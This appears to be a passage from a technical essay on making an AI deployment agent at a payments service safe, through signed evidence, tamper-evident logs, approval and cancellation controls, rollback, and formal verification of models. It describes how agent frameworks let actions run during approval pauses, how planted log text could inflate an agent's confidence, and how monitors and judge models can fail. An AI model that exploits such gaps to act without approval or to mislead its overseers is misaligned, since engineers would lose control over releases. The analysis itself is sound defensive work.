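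Signatures on the shop's other facts have the same limits. A signed scan report proves only that the scanner reported no critical vulnerabilities in build 7c1e, and a signed approval proves only that someone used the engineer's key. Signed telemetry from the canary would prove only that the canary reported its own error rate. Signing does prevent an agent from inventing a scan or writing "approved" into a log, the way the attack by Kekatos and colleagues faked a known recipient, but only if the agent can't use the signing keys.

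### A record that others can recheck

Since any of these facts may turn out to be false, someone has to be able to return to a decision later. For evidence, the log that Baqar and colleagues propose relies on what the agent supplied. An auditor who reads "error rate within limits" can't recalculate anything. For one promotion at the payments service, a useful record would hold the following:

| Part of the decision | What to store | What a later reader can check |
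|---|---|---|
| The action | Build digest, times of the request and the installation, final result | Whether the build that went live is the one the gate allowed |
| Tests | Version of the tests, who owns them, every attempt | Whether a rerun hid a failure |
| R1 | The full scan report, versions of the scanner and its catalogue | Whether the report was clean, and whether a new scan agrees |
| R2 | Requests and errors for each version, the period they cover, every earlier look | The calculation, including false alarms from repeated looks |
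| R3 | The engineer's account, the time, the change as the engineer saw it | Whether the approval covered this change and was still valid |
| The verdict | Versions of the rules, the gate and the model, and the agent's proposal | Whether the gate gives the same verdict again |

The record should include the final result of each edit, because a requested edit can fail. In the sessions that Khan and K S studied, 1.1% of the edits the agent requested never succeeded, and a log of only the requests would have listed them as done.

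Khan and K S also built a log that reveals tampering. Each entry *e* carries a fingerprint *h* computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If somebody changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The prototype checked 42,398 entries in about a third of a second and detected a single altered entry. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the fingerprints, so the shop should regularly copy the latest one to a system that neither the agent nor the log's operators can change. The chain also won't contain events that nobody recorded.

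Keeping everything can also expose secrets. In 16 of the 45 sessions, the raw logs contained text that looked like passwords or access tokens. The prototype avoids this by storing only the type of each event and a scrambled file name, without commands, messages or output, but a reader then can't tell whether a test passed. The shop could keep scan reports, test output and approved changes in a separate store with restricted access, and put only their fingerprints in the log. It would have to keep that store for as long as anyone might question a release.

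A reader with all of this can rerun the gate and should get the same verdict. Rerunning the language model may not reproduce its proposal, so for a judgement under R6, the record can show what the agent read and answered, but not whether the answer was right.

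## Stopping and undoing a decision

Engineers can use a good record to explain a bad release afterwards, but customers need somebody to stop or undo the release. The case for a check around the agent depends on the system staying safe when a decision is refused or fails. For the payments service, engineers must be able to stop the agent before an action takes effect, and the pipeline must be able to return to a working version if they are too late.

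### What operators expect of "stop"

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. Most frameworks let an agent pause for approval, and let an operator cancel a run or set a timeout. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, wrote down what operators expect of these controls and tested six open-source frameworks in July 2026. None met all four expectations:

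| Control | What an operator expects | Frameworks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No action that needs approval runs between the pause and the decision | All five that can ask before acting |
| Rejection | A rejected action never runs | The same five |
| Resumption | Each action runs at most once | Two of the five tested |
| Cancellation and timeouts | Nothing more takes effect once the caller sees that the run has stopped | All six for cancellation, three for timeouts |

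The six frameworks were LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. Khan tested small scripted workflows with no language model, so the frameworks themselves caused the violations.

The approval failure happens when an agent does two things at once. Suppose that in one step the shop's agent issues a call to change the schema, which needs an engineer's approval, and a call to promote the build that uses the new tables. The framework starts both. The approval request pauses the schema change, but the promotion continues on a separate branch of the workflow. The framework doesn't return control until the step ends, so by the time the engineer can reject the schema change, the new version is already live on the old tables.

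Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find out which actions still run while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval.

Both versions of LangGraph resume a paused step by running it again from the beginning, so a step that sends a payment before asking for approval will send it twice. Cancellation often fails because the tool is running on a separate thread that the framework can't interrupt, so the tool finishes its work even though the caller sees "cancelled".

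Real models can trigger the approval failure. Khan ran four models on three tasks in LangGraph, 100 times each, and in 215 of the 1,200 runs an action took effect while the run was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs and DeepSeek's model for none. These results are weak evidence of how often the failure occurs in everyday use, because Khan chose tasks that provoke it and built the workflow so that the failure occurred whenever a model issued the calls together. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time.

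Delivery work may be more exposed than customer service. Khan also tried five jobs with two independent steps, such as deploying a build and notifying the team, and GPT-4o issued both calls at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, but an approval step shouldn't depend on that. In the example, the shop's own gate would still block the promotion, because R3 requires an approval of that build. The danger is greatest where the framework's pause is the only check.

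### Holding actions outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. Before an action takes effect, the tool has to send SoundGate the identifier of the run and a key that names the action. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
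3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework still runs its branches in parallel, but a branch can't change anything without a release. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate in place, no action took effect during a pause. In 20 customer-service conversations, SoundGate also released all 20 legitimate changes, adding about a millisecond to each.

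Khan verified a model of these rules. One tool proved that the rules hold when requests arrive one at a time, another checked nearly 75 million states with requests arriving in any order, and a third extended the result to any number of runs and actions. Khan tested, but did not prove, that the real program matches the model, and found no difference over 12 million random operations. The work uncovered two bugs, one of which let SoundGate release the same action twice.

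All of this assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through SoundGate, though Khan also shows how to make the operating system block network traffic from a tool that bypasses it. SoundGate can't recall an action after releasing it.

Some of these rules could block the rollback that R4 requires. If an engineer sees the canary failing and cancels the agent's run, SoundGate would reject every later action from that run, including the rollback. If SoundGate had already released the rollback but the command failed halfway, it would reject a second attempt under the same key as a duplicate. If SoundGate were down, no action could go ahead. The monitor that enforces R4 therefore needs its own run, a new key for each attempt, permission to roll back without approval, and a way to act when SoundGate is unavailable. Repeated attempts are safe if each one installs the same earlier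 build, identified by its digest.

Cancelling a promotion is also of limited use once it has started reaching servers. If it stops halfway, some servers run the new version and others the old one, and somebody still has to choose which to keep.

### Restoring, compensating, or neither

Suppose a release drops the database column that holds customers' discount codes, because the new version is supposed to calculate discounts from other data. The new version gets some discounts wrong and charges those customers full price.

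*Restoring* puts the system back in its earlier state. The pipeline can reinstall the old build in a minute or two, but the old build reads the missing column, so it fails. Restoring the whole database from a backup would bring the column back but erase every payment recorded since the backup. If somebody saved a copy of the column before the release, the shop can restore only the column, but it will have no values for customers who signed up after the copy was made.

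*Compensating* means taking a new action to offset an effect that nobody can erase. For example, a shop that overcharged customers can refund them. Both the charge and the refund stay on their statements, and a customer who went overdrawn in between may have paid a fee that the refund doesn't cover.

Some effects can't be stopped or undone. A shop can't unsend receipts that show the wrong price, and it can't recover the codes in a deleted column if nobody copied it.

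The usual precaution is to split the change into two releases. The first stops using the column but leaves it in place, and the second drops it weeks later, when nobody expects to need the old build again. Until then, the old build still works, so the team can roll back by reinstalling it. A gate could enforce this by blocking the removal of any column that the current or previous build reads, provided the pipeline keeps a reliable list of the columns each build reads.

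### Undoing repairs that make things worse

An agent that repairs a live system may have to try several things, and each failed attempt can add to the damage. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, propose a safety property for such agents, which they call *transactional no-regression*. It starts from a severity score for each state *s* of the system:

μ(*s*) = w₁ · (alerts) + w₂ · (breached service targets) + w₃ · (unhealthy machines)

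The weights are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinite. The agent makes each repair as a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS notes the state before the first command, runs the commands, and compares the scores:

keep the repair if μ(after) ≤ μ(before); otherwise undo it

In one of the paper's examples, severity is 15 when the agent installs a faulty version of a service. It rises to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and severity returns to 15. In another example, the agent moves work off a machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 while copies of the service restart, then falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the change.

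Chen and colleagues show by induction that severity between transactions never exceeds its level when the agents detected the fault, because a repair is kept only if it doesn't raise severity, and undoing a repair restores the previous level. This result requires that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a transaction restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS tries to meet the second condition by rejecting commands it can't reverse or replacing them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

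The guarantee covers only the states that other agents see between transactions, but customers are also affected by the states in the middle of a transaction, including the 30. The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents are only reading, which isn't true of a live service whose traffic can double in a minute. Chen and colleagues concede that exact undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems, which account for most of the trouble with the discount codes. The score also includes only what somebody measures. A version that overcharges customers may raise no alerts, in which case STRATUS would keep it.

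Undoing failed attempts helped the agents succeed. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems on the benchmark AIOpsLab, while the best competing agent solved 6. When Chen and colleagues allowed only one attempt per problem, STRATUS solved 2. When they allowed more attempts but no undoing, it solved 3. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap between 3 and 9 is unlikely to be due to chance. A second benchmark gives weaker support. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems there, but in eight of the 18, the artificial fault disappeared when the affected copies restarted. Many real faults, such as a wrong setting, would return after a restart.

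The no-regression property doesn't help meet R4's 10-minute deadline, because an agent that leaves a failed canary running never makes the severity worse but still breaches R4. STRATUS also took an average of 812 seconds, or more than 13 minutes, per AIOpsLab problem. The monitor should therefore roll the canary back first and let the agent look for the cause afterwards. The monitor might still have to wait for a repair to finish, because only one agent may change the system at a time. A limit of 20 commands doesn't limit the time they take, so the shop would need to add a time limit well under 10 minutes.

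### Recording what the rollback did

Sometimes the rollback itself fails. If the pipeline has already written "rolled back" in its log, engineers will believe the old version is running when it isn't. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that updates a robot arm's software, where running the wrong version could cause a dangerous movement.

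They call a state *provisional* when a new version is live but the log doesn't yet contain a final result for it. A canary is the main example. Before the pipeline enters a provisional state, it has to prepare a rollback procedure that includes a note of the old version. Each provisional state also has a deadline by which the pipeline must either confirm the new version or roll back. If anything goes wrong in the meantime, the pipeline follows a fixed order:

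1. It runs the rollback procedure.
2. If the procedure finishes without an error, it writes ROLLED_BACK in the log.
3. If the procedure fails, it writes FAILED, with both the original error and the one from the rollback.

The record comes last because the outcome isn't known until then. The method is called "audit-first" because the log determines which version should be running, and the pipeline changes the live system to match.

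Qin and colleagues injected errors at 12 points, 50 times each, and checked whether the log matched the live version. It matched in all 600 trials. When they repeated the trials with a pipeline that wrote FAILED without attempting a rollback, the log matched in only 200 of 600.

In 200 of the 600 successful trials, the injected error broke the rollback procedure itself, so the new version stayed live and the log correctly showed FAILED. The other pipeline ended every trial with the new version live and FAILED in the log, but Qin and colleagues counted that as agreement only in the trials where a rollback would have failed anyway. It is simpler to compare how often the old version came back, which was in 400 of 600 trials with the method and in none without it. The zero was certain in advance because the other pipeline never attempted a rollback, so the useful result is that the method worked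 as designed wherever a rollback was possible.

Qin and colleagues argue informally for the pipeline's properties, without a machine-checked proof. They also injected only errors that the program could catch, so their tests didn't cover the operating system killing the pipeline during a rollback. If that happens, nothing is left running to finish the rollback or write the record, and an engineer has to do both by hand.

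The shop can adopt most of this directly for R4. The pipeline would prepare the rollback before sending the canary any traffic, and the R4 monitor would keep the deadline in a separate process so the deadline survives a pipeline crash. A FAILED record should page an engineer at once, because it means the shop has breached R4 or is about to.

The shop needs to change two details of the published code. First, the pipeline writes ROLLED_BACK if the rollback procedure reports no error. That is reasonable on the robot, where the procedure changes a single entry in a table of active versions. At the shop, a rollback command may return while half the servers are still switching over, so the pipeline should check which build digest each server is running before it writes the record. Second, the code starts monitoring for errors only after the new version is in place. A change to one table entry can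 hardly stop halfway, but an installation across many servers can, so the shop also has to monitor for errors during installation.

### What happens in real use

Research of this kind rarely reaches production. Of the 1,003 cloud studies whose setting Balasubramanian could determine, 15.8% used production data or a production deployment. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (November 2026), Hapuarachchi searched for public reports of eight recovery mechanisms in real use, such as resuming from a saved point or undoing the agent's edits. The search was repeated for each of 50 systems (12 platforms for long-running agents, 26 coding tools and 12 research prototypes).

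None of the 128 such reports was about a research prototype. The run recovered fully in 19 reports, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the other 10. Rollback led to a full recovery in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved point did in 1 of 27.

The 14 failures in 15 rollback results don't measure how often rollback fails in everyday use. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was on GitHub's issue pages, where people go when something breaks and have no reason to mention an undo that worked. Hapuarachchi also recorded at most one result per system and mechanism, so a feature that thousands of people use every day counts once, and nobody knows how many successful uses there were for each complaint. Language models did most of the classification, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

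The reports are more useful for showing how recovery fails. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit by the agent and lost their own unsaved work. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, a user found that "revert" undid the main agent's edits but not those of the agents it had delegated work to. In both cases, the undo covered different changes from those the user had in mind. The shop could make the same mistake if the agent changed a feature flag or setting along with the build and the rollback restored only the build.

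None of the 38 tools and platforms could compensate for what an agent had done to an outside system. Two could clean up only their own half-finished writes. Researchers had tested compensation on benchmarks in three prototypes, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using it in practice. If the shop wants automatic refunds after a bad release, it will probably have to build them itself. Those refunds would also need their own rules because they are payments.

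Logs had the best record. They led to a full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and to outright failure in none, because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair the damage by hand.

### May an agent act alone if the action is reversible?

A popular compromise is to let agents take reversible actions freely but require a person's approval for the rest. Ji and colleagues recommend a similar rule, with mandatory confirmation for actions that are irreversible or broad in scope. The compromise reduces the number of approval requests, so engineers are more likely to read them, and it lets a rollback start without waiting for anyone.

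It can be hard to decide which actions count as reversible. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend their own abilities, sorts tools into levels by how well it can undo their effects. It can fully reverse some effects, but for others it can restore only the agent's own state, and the result may already be visible outside the system. But L3M moves a tool to a safer level if the tool's permissions limit its reach. Sending code to a named repository therefore ranks alongside editing a local file, even though L3M can't undo a send. If new code in that repository triggers a deployment, an agent could release software under a rule meant for file edits.

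Sorting by tool also doesn't account for circumstances. The shop can reverse a promotion if the tables haven't changed, but not if the same release dropped a column. Reversibility can also change with time, because an hour after a promotion, customers may have saved data in a format that the old version can't read. Actions can also be reversible individually but not together. Suppose the agent deletes an old build to save space, which is harmless because the pipeline can rebuild it in half an hour. It then promotes a new build, which is also fine as long as the old one is available. If the new build fails, the shop can't restore the old one within R4's 10-minute limit.

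Even a perfect undo doesn't repair the harm done before it. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 payments a minute, a new version wrongly declines one payment in ten, and it takes 10 minutes to notice and roll back. The shop loses 50 payments if the version was a canary with 5% of the traffic, and 1,000 if it was fully promoted. The two actions are equally reversible, so a rule based on reversibility would treat them alike.

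Another approach is to delay the moment when an action becomes irreversible. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a virtual machine and holds back any action that its policy doesn't settle. It holds file changes and outgoing requests much as Tether does, and gives the agent a stand-in reply so it can continue while a request waits. After seeing what the agent did next, a language model or a person decides whether to allow the action. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this cut the rate of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it.

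KAIROS can't hold a request if the agent needs the real answer to continue, and that is the normal case for a canary, whose whole purpose is to find out how real customers' requests turn out. The shop can only limit how many customers take part. It would do better to drop the word "reversible" and let the agent act alone when the gate can confirm three things:

- The old build is still available, and the pipeline has tested it against the database as it will be after the change.
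- The new version will receive no more than a set share of traffic until the canary's results meet R2.
- The monitor that enforces R4 is already running.

A 5% canary would usually qualify, but a release that drops a column the old build still reads never would. The gate has to run these checks before the canary starts, because no rollback can meet R4 if the shop discovers at the eight-minute mark that the old build no longer works.

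## What can be proved about the model itself

Suppose a new build is ready for a canary at 17:40 on a Friday. The gate has confirmed that the old build still works, the canary's traffic is capped and the R4 monitor is running. The policy permits the agent to start the canary, wait until Monday or ask an engineer, and only R6, "Avoid risky releases at busy times", bears on the choice. No proof about the gate can show that the agent chose well, because the model made the choice. Researchers can prove properties of some learned models, provided the model is small and somebody can state exactly what it should do.

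### A small model of canary health

Suppose the shop trains a classifier that scores each canary, and the pipeline promotes a canary only if its score is at least 0. The classifier is a tree ensemble. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the measurements and ends in a number, and the score is the sum of those numbers. Here is an ensemble of two trees, where "excess errors" means the canary's error rate minus the old version's:

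| | Excess errors up to 1 point | 1 to 2 points | Over 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Tree B, if responses are up to 100 ms slower | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Tree B, if responses are over 100 ms slower | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The shop wants more errors never to raise the score:

for all canaries *x* and *y* that differ only in their errors: if errors(*x*) ≤ errors(*y*), then score(*x*) ≥ score(*y*)

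An SMT solver searches for two canaries that break this rule, and here it finds a pair. Both are 150 ms slower. The one with 0.8 points of excess errors scores 1 − 2 = −1, so it stays a canary. The one with 1.5 points scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the pipeline promotes it. A model can learn such a quirk from a few unusual releases in its training data. If the shop changes the last two numbers in the bottom row to −3, the solver finds no such pair, which proves that the rule holds for every possible canary.

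This takes more effort with a hundred trees. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) describes a 100-tree model of how the ground moves in an earthquake, and a proof that stronger shaking never lowers the model's score. Checking the whole model took 480 seconds, while checking each tree separately took under a second per tree. The separate checks are enough if every tree passes, because the score is the sum of the trees' outputs. But a tree can fail its check even when the whole model obeys the rule, because a rise in another tree's output may offset the fall. For harder properties, *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) offers a method that gives upper and lower bounds when an exact answer would take too long.

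The proof rules out one kind of absurd decision, but it doesn't show that the scores are any good, because a model that gives every canary the same score also passes this check.

### Bounds on a neural network

A neural network replaces the yes-or-no questions with arithmetic. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In a common design, called ReLU, it outputs the sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. A typical claim about a network *N* has the form:

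for every input *x* in a region *X*: *N*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*

A verifier tries to prove the claim or find an input that breaks it. Suppose *x* is the canary's excess errors in percentage points, and a two-neuron network computes the score:

h₁ = max(0, *x* − 1)

h₂ = max(0, *x* − 3)

score = 1 − h₁ + h₂

This time the pipeline promotes only canaries that score above 0, and the shop wants to prove that no canary with 2 to 4 points of excess errors does. *Bound propagation* pushes the whole range of inputs through the network at once:

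| Range of *x* | h₁ | h₂ | Score is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |

The bound in the top row is correct but too loose to prove the claim. It combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at *x* = 2, with the highest h₂, which occurs at *x* = 4, and no canary has both. Splitting the range in half removes that combination, and the bounds in the two lower rows together prove the claim for infinitely many values of *x*.

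Splitting requires a lot of computation in larger networks. Each neuron that could be zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Many practical checks are much easier. Some early checks of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions took days or never finished, and a yearly competition now allows about two minutes for each check.

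Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour, to 138 million. The largest figure overstates what the tools can do, because some of the problems for that network concern a change to a single pixel. The networks in the set devoted to vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had at most 76,000 parameters. Another set included transformers with at least 500,000 parameters, but only five numbers in their input could vary.

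The verifiers also make mistakes, so they belong to the trusted base. The winner gave one wrong answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94, counting any missing counterexamples. The runner-up, which one team built with Claude Code in two months, had no wrong answers recorded. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

In one set of problems, the task is to recognise sentences with a particular meaning, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, however the user phrases them. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The proofs cover only the small network. If the language model turns an unusual phrasing into numbers outside the verified region, the proofs don't apply to that phrasing.

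### From a classifier to an agent

An agent that judges releases is a language model, and a claim about it needs the same parts. For an image classifier, the region *X* can be every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step in each colour of each pixel. For R6, *X* would be every set of logs, metrics and messages that describes a risky release at a busy time. The shop couldn't turn "risky release" or "busy time" into a rule, so nobody can define *X* precisely.

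The shop could ask for a proof about every possible input instead. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of inputs that are 100,000 tokens long is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every input. It concludes that proofs are practical only for sets of inputs with a compact description, such as a pattern or a logical formula.

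Bound propagation can handle a very large number of inputs together if they are all nearly the same. For example, the one-step region around a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images. Text has no comparable region. Adding the word "not" to an engineer's message reverses its meaning, so a region wide enough to contain both versions contains inputs that call for opposite decisions.

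An agent also acts repeatedly. It reads a log, runs a test, reads the result and decides what to do next, so each output affects the next input. A proof about a whole run therefore needs a description of everything the tools might return. Loose bounds on the output of one step also enlarge the set of inputs that the proof must cover at the next step.

Even a proof about the model's mathematics might not cover the model that the vendor runs. *Sable* (2026) explains that computers round numbers as they go, so the results depend on the order of additions and on how the server groups requests. One changed token can change every token after it. *Sable* presents a method for proving that a server ran an exactly specified version of a model. Earlier systems of this kind could prove a single run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. Such a proof could show the shop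 which model judged a release, but not whether the judgement was sound.

Unlike a proof about the gate, a proof about a model's weights also becomes void whenever the vendor updates the model.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that mathematical results including Rice's theorem make universal verification of general-purpose AI impossible. The theorem, from 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

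No verifier can tell, for every release script, whether the script will ever install a vulnerable build. Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a script that runs P and then installs a vulnerable build. The script installs that build exactly when P finishes, so the verifier could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem therefore rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every program, but it still allows a proof about one particular program, such as the shop's gate. It also allows a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", and the shop can refuse to run any script that gets this result.

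The theorem also does not apply to a single decision by a language model with a fixed limit on its input and fixed rounding. Such a model has finitely many inputs, so in principle a program could try them all. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the same distinction for software in general: most interesting questions are undecidable when a program's memory is unlimited but decidable when the number of states is finite. That number usually grows exponentially with the number of components. In practice, trying all 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ inputs of a language model is as impossible as solving an undecidable problem, but no theorem rules out a cleverer method that exploits the model's structure.

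*The Verification Gap* also says that an effective safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees, which isn't true of every check. A gate for R1 compares a digest and a few fields of a scan report, and it blocks vulnerable builds however complex the agent is. The claim is more plausible for R6, where a good check has to make much the same judgement as the agent.

### Proofs that use a model's internal structure

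A verifier could do better than brute force if it knew how a model reaches its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They worked out how the models did it and used this to prove minimum levels of accuracy. They compared 102 ways of constructing the proof, and the shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model. The main obstacle to extending the method to larger models was what they call structureless errors, which are small departures from the explanation that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these worst cases add up.

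By September 2026, researchers had applied a related method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent each input token change slightly. The paper confirms this for 45 of 50 samples when only the 20 leading candidates are considered, and for 20 of 50 with the whole vocabulary. The changes were at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the result doesn't cover replacing even one word. It also relies partly on an error estimate from sampling, which the researchers doubled for safety, so it isn't a complete proof.

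Computation time rose steeply with model size. Checking which token gets the most attention in the model's second layer took about 22 seconds per sample in GPT-2 small and about 2,700 seconds in GPT-2 medium, which has less than three times as many parameters.

Another hope is to read what a model "believes" from its internal activity, which would again allow the kind of proof that researchers construct for rational agents. Interpretability researchers usually train a simpler stand-in network whose active parts, called features, have readable labels. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows that these readings can be fragile. In one example, a small change in wording changed the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen to features about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the labels would have let the request through.

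They also proved limits on how far the stand-ins for GPT-2 can depart from the real model when synonyms replace words. Retraining one stand-in reduced its proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20 features provably stayed active. They had to check each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the full model. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's own predicted next token in 21% of cases.

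If these methods worked on the models that companies use today, they could prove that an agent's verdict on a release doesn't depend on small changes in wording. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the verdict is correct, since the same proof would hold for an agent that consistently calls risky releases safe.

### Learned parts inside the gate

A learned component can also become part of the gate, where it is easy to overlook. Baqar and colleagues' example policy allows a canary rollback if the agent's confidence exceeds 0.8. A solver can prove that the gate applies this threshold correctly to every request. But the model supplies the confidence value, and the proof does not establish how often a rollback with a confidence of 0.91 is the right decision.

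That depends on the model's *calibration*. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(the decision is right, given that the confidence is *c*) = *c*

If a calibrated agent gives a confidence of 0.9 for each of 200 rollbacks, about 180 of them should be right. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence scores useful. A model that always reports 0.85 confidence and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the gate would let through every mistake it makes.

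Calibration can also change when a vendor retrains a model. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report compared the probabilities the model gave to answers on a multiple-choice test with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely after the model's initial training, but less closely after the further training that made it an assistant. This is a reason to measure calibration again after every update. It doesn't show how often a current agent is right when it reports a confidence of 0.91, because GPT-4 is now an old model and the comparison used its internal probabilities rather than a confidence written in a reply.

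Measuring it is difficult for rollbacks because once the canary is gone, nobody finds out whether it would have recovered. The shop would have to leave some doubtful canaries running on a small share of traffic, or have engineers judge old cases without seeing the agent's answer. An attacker might also be able to raise the agent's confidence by planting reassuring text in a log. Low confidence can also delay a rollback that R4 requires, so the R4 monitor should act on measured error rates and ignore the agent's confidence.

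Many designs add another model as a judge. The evidence for this is mixed but fairly encouraging. In Bindschaedler's simulation, a reviewing agent prevented most of the remaining harm. Anthropic's classifier caught most of the planted dangerous commands but missed some real cases of overstepping.

A judge adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent and the judge each wrongly call 10% of risky releases safe. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of risky releases. If both rely on the same misleading log, the figure could be close to 10%. Two copies of one model reading the same evidence are more likely to fail together than a model and an engineer with different information.

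Formal logic can make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Grading the Graders* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes its reasoning as formal steps and Lean checks that each step follows logically. The model still chooses the statements and decides which cases to cover. An agent could argue that a release changes only text, that text changes are never risky, and that this release is therefore safe. Lean would accept the argument even if the release also changed how the shop calculates tax.

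Barke and Murali suggest connecting such judgements with explicit rules. For example, the shop could state that any release that changes prices is risky. If the judge then labels a release "changes prices" and "not risky", the gate can detect the contradiction and call an engineer, although it can't tell which label is wrong. Barke and Murali also describe systems in which a language model writes a small program to decide whether a term applies, instead of judging each case itself. For R6, that would give engineers a definition of "risky" that they could read, correct and analyse with a solver. The definition would still be a proxy, like the evening freeze, but possibly a better one.

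### The guaranteed-safe AI debate

A more ambitious programme aims to prove things about the effects of an AI system's actions. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system by three components:

- A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings respond to its outputs.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee, with numbers, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

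At the payments service, the specification might be that a promotion has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping payments. The world model would describe the servers, the database and the customers. Such a system would address the outcome claim, which a gate that enforces R1 to R3 does not address.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list specific dangers and examine each one. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that weights are hopeless to reason about directly, even in a model with only a few billion parameters, and that proofs that treat rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to real systems. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification as one method among several,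 and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

Andrew Dickson raises a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars as his example. Engineers had guarantees about the spacecraft's software but none about the physical landing, which a faulty transistor could have ruined. Dickson doubts that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

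*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as the true value always lies within the model's bounds. A model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, for example, without predicting the temperature itself. The guarantee can also be a limit on a probability, and it can cover a short period, after which the system needs a new proof or switches to a safe mode. In one such design, the verifier shows only that a simpler backup controller could still take over, not that the advanced controller will behave well. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how long a period such guarantees can cover. It adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

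Both sides are right about different parts of the payments service. Suppose the database accepts 500 connections, and the shop runs 20 servers that can each open at most 20. The new version then needs at most 400 connections, so it can't exhaust the database however much traffic arrives. This bound is simple, and tight enough to prevent a real kind of outage. No similar bound shows that customers will understand a new payment page. It is certain that between 0% and 100% of them will complete their purchase, but that is useless for deciding on a release. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strongest for effects like these, where a bound that is safe to assume is too wide to help.

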